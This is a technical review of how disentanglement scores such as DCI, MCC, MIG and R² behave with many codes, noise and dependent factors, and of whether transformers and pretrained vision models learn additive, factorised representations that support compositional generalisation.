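Joshi and colleagues prove that if an encoder keeps only some of several independent factors, each in its own code, its DCI disentanglement approaches 1 as the sample grows, because the missing factors add nothing to the importances. An encoder that keeps one factor out of ten can therefore score 1. If an encoder keeps none, it is constant and all its importances are zero. The weighted average over codes is then undefined, and the table gives the score as 0.00 by convention.

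Zhang and Sugiyama avoid this by scoring informativeness separately, but a score based on mean squared error can be high even when the code is uninformative. The score is e^(−MSE), and the constant encoder gets 0.90 because each factor has a variance of 0.1, so always predicting the mean gives an error of 0.1. The random codes also get 0.90. On DCI informativeness, which compares the probe with guessing, the constant encoder gets 0.00 and the random codes get 0.04.

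### More codes than factors

In eight of the ten maps, DCI works on at most four numbers for three factors. Trained networks often have many more codes than factors. Joshi and colleagues tested scores in this setting. They also wrote their maps by hand, and usually used five independent factors and 1,000 samples.

Some of the maps turn the factors into many different linear mixtures, so that no code depends on one factor alone. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although it should stay low however many mixtures there are.

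For example, let y₁ and y₂ be independent factors with variance 1, and let the codes be 2y₁ + y₂ and y₁ + 2y₂. To recover y₁, a linear probe must give the first code a weight of 2/3 and the second −1/3. For y₂ the weights are reversed. Each code is therefore twice as important for one factor as for the other, which gives a DCI disentanglement of 0.08.

Now add two more mixtures, 2y₁ − y₂ and 2y₂ − y₁. A probe can use

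y₁ = ¼(2y₁ + y₂) + ¼(2y₁ − y₂)

y₂ = ¼(y₁ + 2y₂) + ¼(2y₂ − y₁).

Lasso favours small weights, and these add up to 0.5 for each factor, compared with 1 before. If its penalty is weak enough to leave the predictions almost exact, lasso will therefore use one pair of codes for y₁ and the other pair for y₂. DCI disentanglement rises from 0.08 to 1, although all four codes depend on both factors. In each code, 20 per cent of the variance comes from the factor that the probe does not use that code to predict. The share was the same with two codes, so a variance-based distance would not have changed.

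This is a real failure to detect a non-modular map, unlike the case of duplicated codes. Regrouping the numbers doesn't make the map modular, because every number mixes the factors. Extra codes give the probe more ways to cancel the unwanted factors.

The number of factors also seems to matter. With 20 factors, two codes per factor and 1,600 samples, linear mixtures still scored lower than disentangled codes on both DCI and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

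Extra codes can also make a score too low. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over a separate group of codes, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though the factors remained fully recoverable and no code mixed them. MCC matches each factor with only one code, and that code carries less of the factor as the group grows. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. Every score remained stable only when the extra codes were rescaled copies of single factors.

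Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, DCI disentanglement and linear R² reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many codes as factors. For R², this holds only if linear mixing is acceptable.

### High scores for noise

Joshi and colleagues also scored codes drawn at random, independently of the factors. Every score should be close to zero for such codes, but MCC was 0.83 when there were half as many codes as samples and as many factors as codes.

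MCC looks for the largest correlations in a table, and some correlations in a finite sample are large by chance. If a code and a factor are independent, their correlation over n samples typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. For a roughly normal quantity, the chance of a deviation beyond t standard deviations falls off about as fast as e^(−t²/2). Among m codes, the largest deviation is therefore near the t for which m × e^(−t²/2) = 1, which is t = √(2 log m). Multiplying by 1/√n gives a typical best correlation of

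√(2 log m / n).

MCC averages such best matches over the factors. Adding factors adds more terms of about the same size, so it hardly changes the average.

The formula gives only 0.48 where Joshi and colleagues observed 0.83. They attribute the gap to the approximation, which is loose for few codes, and to the heavier tails of small samples. But 0.48 is the value for ten codes and 20 samples, and the exact distribution for normal data gives about 0.42 for the best of ten correlations, which is even further from 0.83. The gap may instead arise because they computed MCC on a held-out fifth of the data, as they did for scores that need a trained probe. That would leave four samples, and a score around 0.8 is unsurprising with so few.

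They advise against trusting MCC when the number of codes exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. Their own formula doesn't support a fixed ratio, because it depends on log m and n separately:

| Codes | Samples | Codes per sample | √(2 log m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 8.2 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

One of their examples, a language model layer with 4,096 codes and a few hundred labelled samples, is therefore at less risk than the ratio of codes to samples suggests. It is safer to follow their other recommendation and report the score for random codes of the same size alongside the real score.

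Linear R² and DCI do not choose the best correlation in this way. R² stayed near zero for noise in all of Joshi and colleagues' settings, because they measured it on samples not used to fit the probe. DCI disentanglement was moderately inflated when samples were few, and Carbonneau and colleagues found that even 20,000 samples may not be enough. With lasso as the probe, noise scored over 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. DCI's formula turns importances into proportions, so a few tiny accidental weights can look like a clean assignment of codes to factors. The problem is visible in DCI informativeness, which is a good reason to report the scores together.

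### The case for scores based on prediction

The distance metrics handle duplicated and constant codes as the definition requires, but they are not better for every encoder because they depend on the spacing of the codes. A random forest splits each code at a threshold, so stretching or shrinking the code does not change what the forest can predict. If the factors are categories such as shape, or if one code is a position and another an angle, there may be no natural way to compare distances between codes.

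DCI also doesn't require researchers to assign numbers to factors in advance. They can use the importance matrix to suggest an assignment and to help find which codes went wrong.

The variance metric also has the advantage of working from an ordinary sample. The distance metrics compare images within a slice, but hardly any two images in a sample share the exact value of a continuous factor, so we have to sort the values into bins, within which the factor still varies. For a perfect code of an evenly spread factor, ten bins leave 1 per cent of the variance inside the bins, which matters little for the variance metric. But the diameter of each bin is a tenth of the code's range, so the perfect code can't get a perfect score on a metric that uses diameter. Carbonneau and colleagues observed this effect with another score that takes the largest distance between binned groups.

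When the factors have finitely many values, the distance metrics need less labelling than a probe does, because they require only knowing which images match, whereas a probe requires the values themselves. The distance metrics are also much faster. In Zhang and Sugiyama's experiments on the image datasets, DCI took between 169 and 897 seconds, while the variance metric took at most 0.01 seconds. This difference hardly matters for a final evaluation, but DCI is too slow to use as a training objective.

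When an encoder has about as many codes as factors, a high DCI disentanglement score with a flexible probe, together with high informativeness, is reasonable evidence that the codes are close to modular. The same result is weak evidence when there are many more codes than factors. A high β-VAE score is weak evidence in both cases.

### The missing comparison on trained networks

Hand-written maps show how a score can be wrong, but trained networks may rarely produce such maps. To find out how often they do, we would need many trained networks whose modularity we can establish independently of the scores under test.

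The benchmark 3D Shapes would suit this comparison. It has six factors and 480,000 combinations, few enough to encode them all and tabulate the whole factor-to-code map. From the table we could compute the share of each code's variance that comes from factors other than its main one. This share is itself a distance metric, so a fair comparison would also need an independent criterion. One option is to train a classifier to predict the object's colour from the code for colour on some shapes, then test it on the others. If the code is modular, the classifier should stay accurate on the new shapes, and neither DCI nor the distance metrics use this accuracy. The best score would be the one that most reliably predicts which networks pass this test.

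Nobody seems to have compared how the common scores and the distance metrics rank trained networks. Carbonneau and colleagues compared rankings of trained networks before the distance metrics existed. Julka and colleagues did the same for 45 networks trained on 3D Shapes, but left out the distance metrics. Joshi and colleagues used only hand-written maps and suggest learned encoders for future work.

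Zhang and Sugiyama come closest to testing whether the scores in common use detect a product function. They applied both families of scores to four kinds of network on each of four datasets, which gives 24 pairs of networks to rank. DCI disentanglement had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with the variance metric, which would mean agreement on 19 of the 24 pairs if there were no ties. Its correlation with the radius metric was 0.00, no better than chance. The β-VAE score had a correlation of −0.50 with the mean distance to the median, so the two usually ranked a pair in opposite orders.

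Zhang and Sugiyama warn that these figures do not show which metrics are correct, because a bad result could come from the network, the data or the metric. Two scores can also agree because both are wrong in the same way.

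## What disentanglement can mean when factors depend on one another

Most of the tests described so far used independent factors. In real data, factors usually depend on one another, in one of three ways. They may be correlated even though every combination occurs, as when cows usually appear on grass and camels on sand, but each sometimes appears on the other. Some combinations may never occur, such as a rabbit in front of the sea. Or the factors may be linked by an exact law, as Ohm's law determines the voltage across a resistor given the current and the resistance.

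### Correlated factors that occur in every combination

Correlation between factors changes many scores, but it cannot change whether a map is a product function, because that definition contains no probabilities. Suppose that, in the running example, red squares and blue circles each make up 45 per cent of the data, and red circles and blue squares each make up 5 per cent. The map m′ still separates colour from shape, but its colour code now carries 0.53 bits of information about shape, because colour itself does. The mutual information gap (MIG) falls from 1 to 0.47, and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity falls from 1 to 0.72. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, the MIG of a perfectly disentangled encoder fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99.

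The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can err in the other direction. Joshi and colleagues consider two factors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and an encoder with the codes y₁ + εy₂ and εy₁ + y₂, where ε is between 0 and 1. The correlation between each code and its main factor is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

For ε = 0.5, this correlation is 0.89 when ρ is 0, 0.94 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9. The encoder mixes the factors equally in all three cases, but at ρ = 0.9 the factors are almost the same variable, so a mixture of them correlates strongly with both. In the simulations, a linearly mixed encoder reached an MCC of 0.97.

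Joshi and colleagues state that the MCC of such encoders approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1, but this depends on the weights. For the codes rotated by 45°, the MCC falls from 0.71 towards 0.5 as the factors' correlation rises, because one code is the difference between the factors, which removes what they share.

When Joshi and colleagues varied correlation and mixing separately, low DCI disentanglement scores came mainly from mixing, although their summary says that DCI penalises correlation. DCI was close to 0 for every mixed encoder at nearly any correlation, and close to 1 for unmixed encoders, with some sensitivity to correlation when there were few factors. They call the low scores false negatives because the mixed codes lose no information, but the scores are correct as a measure of modularity. For correlated factors they recommend R², which is stable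 but also gives a high score to any invertible linear mixture.

### Why independent codes are the wrong target

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, showed that correlation also affects what networks learn. Variational autoencoders assume the codes are independent. If the factors are correlated, a model with one code per factor will generate rare combinations too often, producing, for example, as many cows on sand as cows on grass. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under smoothness conditions, such a model can match the distribution of the data only if its codes mix the factors. For example, the 45° rotation that makes two correlated normal factors independent also gives exactly the assumed distribution after rescaling.

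"On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data" reports results from 4,260 networks, most of them trained on images with one pair of correlated factors. Existing methods failed to separate the pair. In one setting where object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, even the network with the best DCI score out of 180 had two codes that mixed them. One code followed the main line of the correlation and the other ran across it, much like a 45° rotation of the two factors. Using a few labels after training, or training on pairs of related images, could correct this.

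Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, calculate how much requiring independence weakens the correlation between codes and their factors. They look for linear codes that each correlate as strongly as possible with their own factor under various constraints. The table applies their formulas to two factors with a correlation of 0.8.

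| Constraint on the codes | First code, up to scale | Correlation with y₁ | Product function |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | y₁ | 1.00 | yes |
| uncorrelated with each other | 2y₁ − y₂ | 0.89 | no |
| uncorrelated with the other factor | y₁ − 0.8y₂ | 0.60 | no |

In the last row, the code for y₁ must be uncorrelated with y₂. Even y₁ itself fails this requirement, because the two factors are correlated. To meet it, the encoder has to subtract part of y₂, which makes the code depend on both factors.

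A weaker requirement is that the codes be independent among items that share a value of one factor. The map m′ satisfies this, since all red objects have the same colour code. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, point out that this requirement can still remove useful information if the labels are coarse. Suppose the label "walking" covers both strolls and brisk walks, and one user mostly strolls. Among the walking samples, a code that records pace will be correlated with the code for the user, so the requirement would tend to remove pace from the representation. Their method uses clustering to find subgroups like strolls and brisk walks, and requires independence only within each one. On seven datasets, its accuracy averaged 7.8 per cent higher than the best alternative's.

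### Combinations that never occur

If the data contains only red squares and blue circles, each colour slice and each shape slice has one member, so there is nothing to compare within a slice. The product distance is zero for every encoder, including m, and we cannot distinguish m from a product function by any measurement on this data.

A third combination makes a test possible. If red circles also occur, the red slice has two members, and m fails because their first codes are 1 and 3. If an encoder passes, we can predict the codes of the missing blue square by taking the colour code from the blue circle and the shape code from the red square, but we can't check the prediction without a blue square.

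The theorem that a modular and informative encoder has a modular decoder can also fail when some combinations of factors are missing. If the data contain only red squares and blue circles, an encoder could record colour in its first code and leave the second constant. It would be modular, and also informative because shape can be inferred from colour. But it would have no modular decoder, since shape can't be recovered from a constant second code.

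In their category-theoretical paper, Zhang and Sugiyama suggest using relations instead of functions when only some combinations of factor values occur, because a relation can link a combination to no code. Their definition of modularity then requires m to be a product of relations, one for each factor. Such a product links (y₁, y₂) to every pair of a code linked to y₁ and a code linked to y₂.

Requiring the encoder to be a product of relations is too strict. Suppose an encoder links the red square to (a, c), the blue circle to (b, d) and the other two combinations to nothing. A product of relations must link red to a and circle to d, so it must also link the red circle to (a, d). The encoder therefore fails, as does every other encoder for this data. Every encoder passes if we instead use functions on the observed combinations. Zhang and Sugiyama leave partial combinations to future work.

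### Requiring the observed codes to form a product

Roth and colleagues turn the idea of a factorised support into a training criterion that needs no labels. Let S be the set of observed code combinations, and let S× be the set of all combinations of the individual code values. The criterion is that S = S×. To measure the gap, they use the Hausdorff distance, which here is the distance from the most isolated point of S× to its nearest observed neighbour:

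d(S, S×) = max over z in S× of [min over z′ in S of ‖z − z′‖].

For m, S has four members and S× has sixteen. The member of S× farthest from S is (1, 8), which is 4.47 from the nearest observed codes, (3, 4) and (5, 6). For m′, the distance is zero whenever all four objects occur, even if some are rare.

When there are many factors, no dataset contains every combination of their values. Roth and colleagues therefore compute the distance for each pair of codes and add the results. They also train the network to reconstruct its input, because otherwise it could make the distance zero by giving every image the same codes.

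They trained over 20,000 networks on three image benchmarks with various correlations between factors. The table gives the median DCI disentanglement, out of 100, on test images with uncorrelated factors.

| Dataset | Correlations in training | β-VAE | β-VAE with the support criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | none | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| 3D Shapes | three pairs of factors | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| 3D Shapes | one factor with all others | 38.0 | 63.5 |
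| dSprites | none | 32.2 | 49.9 |
| dSprites | one factor with all others | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| MPI3D | none | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| MPI3D | one factor with all others | 11.8 | 16.1 |

The criterion helped in every setting, but correlations still lowered the scores, and on dSprites and MPI3D they left very little disentanglement.

A factorised support does not guarantee a product function. If two factors fill a square, the criterion rules out rotating them by 45°, because the result is a diamond. But the function in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility proof mixes the factors while mapping the square onto itself, so it still satisfies the criterion. Roth and colleagues rely on the inductive biases of autoencoders to avoid such solutions.

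The criterion also assumes that all combinations of factor values are possible. If only red squares and blue circles exist, an encoder with separate codes for colour and shape gets a positive distance, because the codes for a red circle never appear. An encoder that records colour in one code and keeps the other constant gets a distance of zero. Checking codes in pairs helps only if every pair of values from any two factors occurs. For example, if three binary factors always have an even sum, only four of the eight combinations occur, but any two of the factors take all four pairs of values.

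### Exact laws between factors

Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit with a resistor to illustrate factors that obey exact laws. The factors are the temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Resistance is a fixed linear function of temperature, and V = IR, so two of the factors determine the other two. The effective dimension is the number of factors minus the number of independent constraints, here 4 − 2 = 2.

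We can still test some aspects of modularity. Twelve volts may come from 2 amperes through 6 ohms or from 3 amperes through 4 ohms, and the voltage code should be the same in both cases. If the code contained the current instead, the two codes would differ. But we can't tell whether an encoder reads the voltage from a voltmeter or multiplies the current by the resistance, since both give the same code in every possible circuit.

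An encoder that keeps only T and I loses no information. Joshi and colleagues therefore want a score to remain at 1 when an encoder drops a redundant factor and to fall when it drops an informative one. They tested this with ten factors and encoders that copied some of them:

| Dependence among the factors | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| all independent | 1 however many are lost | falls in proportion to the number lost |
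| one factor is the cube of another | 1 however many are lost | near 1 when only the redundant factor is lost |
| one factor is a function of two others | 1 however many are lost | falls as if all factors were independent |

They conclude that no current metric detects a redundancy involving several factors, but this may be a limitation of the probe rather than of R². They describe the probe as linear in some places and nonlinear in others, but a linear one would explain the results. If one of ten factors is y³, where y is another factor with a standard normal distribution, a linear function of y explains 60 per cent of its variance. The average R² would then be 0.96 if the other nine factors are predicted perfectly. If the redundant factor is instead the product of two independent factors with mean zero, a linear function of them explains none of its variance, and the average would be 0.90.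 A probe that can multiply would recover the product exactly.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of DCI disentanglement. Its proof, mentioned earlier, implies that losing independent factors leaves the score near 1 in large samples, but according to captions elsewhere in the paper, the score declines steadily. Both can be true, depending on how the probe measures importance. The proof assumes that a lost factor has almost no importance for any code, which is what lasso should give. But common implementations of boosted trees rescale the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even if the factor is unpredictable. If each lost factor's importance is spread evenly over the remaining codes, the score is 0.86 with nine codes left, 0.35 with five and 0 with one.

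DCI can also penalise a perfect encoder. If the second factor is the cube of the first, a nonlinear probe can predict either factor from either code. If the probe uses the two codes equally, DCI disentanglement is 0.83 with five factors and 0.98 with twenty. These scores are consistent with the small drop that Joshi and colleagues observed. Lasso avoids the drop because each factor is an exact multiple of its own code.

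### Minimal and sufficient codes

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, propose a definition based on information theory that allows for dependent factors. It also covers nuisances, which are variations in the data, such as shadows, that do not matter for the task. They define two properties for a code zⱼ that should represent the factor yᵢ in data x:

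- zⱼ is minimal if I(zⱼ; x | yᵢ) = 0, which means that once we know the factor, the code tells us nothing more about the data.
- zⱼ is sufficient if I(yᵢ; x | zⱼ) = 0, which means that once we know the code, the data tells us nothing more about the factor.

The corresponding scores are

minimality = average over codes j of maxᵢ I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(zⱼ; x)

sufficiency = average over factors i of maxⱼ I(yᵢ; zⱼ) / I(yᵢ; x).

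In practice, they sort continuous values into bins. The denominators then become the entropies of the code and the factor.

Almudévar and Ortega show that sufficiency is equivalent to two simpler properties together, namely that the codes jointly contain all the information about the factor and that the other codes add no information about it beyond what zⱼ contains. They also show that a minimal code is independent of the other factors and of nuisances once its own factor is known. The converse is false, although they treat this as an equivalence too. For example, a code could record whether another binary factor equals a binary nuisance. If both are fair coin tosses, the code is independent of each one separately, but it still contains information about the data beyond its own factor.

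The link to product functions is simple if there are no nuisances and the encoder is deterministic. A code is then minimal if it is a function of its own factor on the combinations that occur, so it is constant on every slice. It is sufficient if we can recover the factor from that code alone. When all combinations occur, an encoder therefore has minimal and sufficient codes for every factor exactly when it is modular and informative.

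The scores of imperfect encoders, however, depend on how often each combination occurs. The product distance weights each object by its frequency, so the two common objects in the table, the red square and the blue circle, count more than the others.

| Share of each common object | Share of each rare object | MIG of m′ | Minimality of m′ | Minimality of m | Mean-square product distance of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
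| 25% | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 45% | 5% | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

Unlike the MIG, minimality correctly gives m′ a perfect score in every row. But the score of m rises from 0.50 to 1 even though the encoder stays the same. The product distance also improves if we weight it by frequency. If we used the radius and aggregated with the maximum, the distance would stay at 3 until the rare objects disappeared completely.

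Almudévar and Ortega tested their scores on four factors with five values each and 5,000 samples, varying both the dependence between the factors and the amount of mixing in the codes. Only minimality and sufficiency always reached 1 for unmixed codes and rose with dependence for mixed codes. At the strongest dependence, all four factors were identical, so every amount of mixing gave the same codes. In a second test, they added a nuisance to each code, and only minimality fell.

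They also trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets. Sufficiency had the most stable correlation with the accuracy of a classifier trained on 1,000 examples to predict a factor from a single code. This follows partly from its definition, since sufficiency measures how much the best single code reveals about each factor. Minimality consistently correlated with a score for whether each code responds only to changes in its own factor, while most older scores correlated weakly or negatively with that score.

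### Testing each code with the other factors fixed

We can also ask whether a code still depends on one factor when the others are held fixed. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a score called T-MEX. The user first states which factors each code should depend on. For each code and factor, a statistical test then checks whether the two are independent given all the other factors. T-MEX counts the cases in which the test disagrees with what the user stated, so a score of zero is best.

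The tests sometimes err, so even a perfect encoder may not score zero. Suppose each test wrongly reports a dependence with probability α and detects a real one with probability β. If the table has K dependences among N factors and M codes, the expected score of a correct encoder is at most

α(MN − K) + (1 − β)K.

With two codes, two factors, α = 0.05 and β = 1, this is 0.1.

When all combinations of factor values occur and the tests are reliable, T-MEX detects any code that depends on the wrong factor, even if the factors are correlated. Joshi and colleagues found that an unmixed encoder's T-MEX score did not change with correlation. But T-MEX requires each factor to vary while the others stay fixed. In the data with only red squares and blue circles, color and shape always change together, so the tests find no dependence. Every encoder then scores about 2, because the two expected dependences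 are missing. In the circuit, every encoder scores about 4 for the same reason. Minimality fixes only the code's own factor, so it can still detect a voltage code that contains the current.

### Whether unseen combinations should count

Joshi and colleagues want a score to depend only on the encoder, not on correlation between the factors. Almudévar and Ortega want the score of a mixed encoder to rise as the factors become more dependent. Their example is a shape code for fruit that also records colour. Bananas are nearly always yellow, so recording their colour adds little information beyond shape.

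This is true of the fruit in the dataset, but the code would change if someone photographed a red banana. Träuble and colleagues give three reasons to care about such cases. The correlations may differ when someone uses the model, a user may want to change one factor without the other, and a decision may have to ignore a protected attribute that correlates with relevant ones. For these purposes, the score of m in the last row of the table is misleading. A score that follows the data is better for predicting how well the codes will work on more data of the same kind.

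If rare combinations occur in the data, we can serve both purposes by computing the score once with the observed frequencies and once with equal weights. If combinations are possible but missing, such as a red circle, we cannot tell from the data how the encoder treats them. We have to obtain new examples or assume that the encoder behaves the same way on them as on the combinations we observed.

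Combinations that a law forbids cannot be obtained. No circuit has 2 amperes, 6 ohms and 5 volts, so it makes no sense to ask what codes that combination should have. Someone could still photograph a broken voltmeter that shows 5 volts, but then the factor is the meter's reading rather than the voltage, and Ohm's law does not constrain the reading.

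## Whether trained networks factorise, and whether factorising helps them generalise

A trained network may represent colour as a direction across hundreds of numbers rather than in a separate part of its code, and nobody knows in advance which direction. The product distance is of little use here, because it requires knowing which part of the code should represent which factor. But we can recognise the form of a product function in other coordinates.

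### Product functions in unknown coordinates

We can write a product function as a sum of two vectors, one for each factor:

(m₁₁(y₁), m₂₂(y₂)) = (m₁₁(y₁), 0) + (0, m₂₂(y₂)).

Now apply an invertible linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation. Each number may then depend on both colour and shape, but the result is still a sum of a colour vector and a shape vector:

z(y₁, y₂) = u₁(y₁) + u₂(y₂).

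This is an additive factorisation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) call it linear factorisation in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, although u₁ and u₂ can be any functions of their factors.

The vectors are not unique, because we can add the same vector to every colour vector and subtract it from every shape vector without changing the code. The differences between colour vectors are unique, and they span the subspace in which the code moves when colour changes. In a product function, the subspaces for colour and shape share no direction, and an invertible linear change of coordinates preserves this. Conversely, if the subspaces share no direction, we can choose coordinates along each and recover a product function. With three or more factors, the condition is that no subspace shares a direction with the span of the others.

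The codes rotated by 45° pass this test, since y₁ moves them along (1, 1) and y₂ along (−1, 1). The map m from the running example does not. It is perfectly additive:

m(y₁, y₂) = (1, 2) + y₁(4, 4) + y₂(2, 2).

But both factors move the code along the direction (1, 1), so any linear combination of the two codes that changes with colour also changes with shape. This means no linear change of coordinates can turn m into a product function.

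Researchers measure additivity with R², the share of the codes' variance that the best sum of per-factor vectors explains. If the factors are independent, the R² of a single code is the sum of its first-order Sobol indices. For the first code of m, these are 0.8 and 0.2, so R² is 1. A low R² shows that the codes respond to particular combinations of factor values. Factors can still share a direction when R² is high, so we have to check the directions separately.

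### Small transformers and five hidden factors

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn such a geometry by themselves. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token (symbol) in a sequence.

Five hidden random processes generated the data. At each step, three of them each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. The researchers combined the five symbols into a single token. They numbered the 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens from 0 to 431, so there is no sign in a token's number that the token has parts.

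To predict well, the network must keep track of what the tokens so far imply about each process. For a process with three hidden states, this amounts to three probabilities that add up to 1, so two numbers are enough. The two more general processes also need two numbers each. These beliefs are the factors here, and the network could represent them in two ways:

- It could keep the five beliefs in separate subspaces, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.
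- It could keep one joint belief about all 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, which takes 242 dimensions.

Only the first geometry is additive. In the second, the probability of a combination is a product such as p₁p₂, which cannot be written as a function of p₁ plus a function of p₂.

The main experiments used a four-layer transformer with 120 numbers per token. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its internal activity, compared with about 100 before training. The separate geometry would need 10 dimensions and the joint geometry 135. A network with only 120 numbers per token has no room for 135 dimensions, so this result alone does not show that training favours the separate geometry. But Shai and colleagues report similar results for networks with 480 numbers per token, which could have held the whole joint geometry.

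To find the subspace for each process, they varied its symbols while keeping the other four sequences fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned only 12 dimensions. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces shared no direction, so the separation is good but not exact. The two main directions for each process also became nearly orthogonal to those for the others.

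The processes do not have to be fully independent for the network to represent them separately. It still did so in a second experiment, where each process depended on the symbols of those before it in a chain. Separate representations lose no information as long as the processes' hidden states are independent given the tokens.

A third experiment broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. A token that is very unlikely for one process is then probably noise, so it is also poor evidence about the other four. The beliefs become correlated, and the separate geometry can no longer represent them exactly. Even so, the networks compressed their activity to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better, but with 20 per cent noise they stayed close to 10.

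Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward separating factors, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate. The early drop to 10 dimensions fits this conclusion, but we can't tell from the number of dimensions alone that they are the five separate pairs. Older recurrent networks showed a similar pattern, though it was less clear in larger networks.

### How many combinations a network needs to see

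Uselis and colleagues (2025) asked when image networks recognise familiar factors in new combinations. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to name two factors of each image, such as colour and shape. Each factor had n values, and the training images paired each value with only k values of the other factor.

With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy was near 100 per cent on the combinations in the training data but often much lower on the others. For handwritten digits in new colours, digit recognition fell by around 78 per cent. Four times as many images of the same combinations barely helped, but more varied combinations did:

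| Share of combinations in training | Codes | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| under 10% | even a new classifier trained on all combinations recovers the factors poorly | near chance |
| 25 to 75% | factors fully recoverable, additivity emerging | 60 to 80% |
| over 75% | R² above 0.8, factor directions nearly orthogonal | above 90% on most datasets |

The accuracies are biased upward because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network. Additivity and accuracy both rose as the data became more varied, so the experiment cannot show that one caused the other.

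There is a mathematical reason to expect a connection, however. If the codes are additive, we can predict the code of a missing combination:

z(blue square) = z(red square) + z(blue circle) − z(red circle).

With ten colours and ten shapes, 19 suitable combinations determine the other 81. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value can be enough to learn linear classifiers that are correct on every unseen combination.

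The observed combinations must link all the values. Suppose four colours and four shapes are split into two blocks, each with two colours and two shapes, and we observe every combination within a block but none across blocks. Every value then occurs in two combinations. But if we add a vector to the colours of one block and subtract it from that block's shapes, the observed codes stay the same while the codes for combinations across the blocks change. The data therefore do not determine the codes for combinations across the blocks.

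Classification needs a further condition. The formula correctly predicts the missing codes of m, but these codes lie on a line in the order square, circle, square, circle, so no linear classifier can recover the shape. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the vectors for all values of both factors span 2n − 1 dimensions. This assumption is stricter than necessary, because the two codes of m′ span too few dimensions to meet it, yet linear classifiers can recover both factors from them.

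Uselis and colleagues then tested pretrained networks by assuming that their codes were additive. They estimated the vector for each value from two combinations per value and used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. No network was accurate on every factor, though all of them identified the background of rendered animal pictures with more than 90 per cent accuracy. CLIP, which learns from images with captions, did best on colours, while DINOv2, which learns from images alone, did best on shape, size and orientation.

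### Why the directions should be orthogonal

A product function needs subspaces that share no direction, but a linear change of coordinates can make them meet at any angle. The angle affects how well a classifier trained on only some combinations of factor values generalises to the rest. The table gives two sets of codes for the same four objects.

| Object | Rectangular codes | Slanted codes |
|---|---|---|
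| Red square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Blue circle | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |

Both sets are additive, and both allow a perfect linear classifier for colour. Suppose we train one on each set without the blue square, choosing the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. With the rectangular codes, the boundary is where the first code equals 1, which puts the blue square on the correct side. With the slanted codes, it is where the first code equals 3, so the classifier wrongly classifies the blue square as red.

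Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, turn this into a theorem about k factors with two values each. They assume a linear classifier for each factor, trained on fixed codes by gradient descent with a logistic loss. After training on any permitted set, the classifiers must be correct on all 2ᵏ combinations, and their probabilities must not depend on which permitted set was used. The permitted sets can be either all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations or those with one reference combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor.

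Under these conditions, the codes must be additive, and changes in different factors must move them in orthogonal directions. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin.
2. In a training set built around a reference combination, only one example has the other colour, so it must lie exactly on the margin. Any combination can play this role.
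3. Since all the sets give the same boundary, every combination lies on the margin of that boundary. The score for colour therefore depends only on colour.
4. Further calculation shows that the shortest line between the two colour classes joins two combinations that differ only in colour. Changing the colour therefore moves the code by the same vector whatever the shape, which makes the codes additive.
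5. This vector is perpendicular to the colour boundary. Changing the shape does not affect the colour score, so it moves the code parallel to that boundary. The two directions are therefore orthogonal.

In this setting, additive codes with orthogonal directions are also sufficient. An informative product function satisfies both conditions if each factor has its own coordinates.

However, codes can allow perfect linear classification without being additive. If we move the blue circle in the rectangular codes from (2, 1) to (3, 2), colour and shape remain linearly separable, but the codes are no longer additive. The 2026 paper gives examples with perfect classification and an R² as low as 0.32. The theorem therefore depends on the strong requirement that retraining on different combinations never changes the probabilities.

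### How close pretrained vision models come

Uselis and colleagues measured both properties in three families of pretrained models: CLIP, SigLIP (which also learns from captioned images) and DINO. They first kept only the directions that linear classifiers use and rescaled these to equal variance, so that a few large directions could not dominate R². On three image datasets, the models scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

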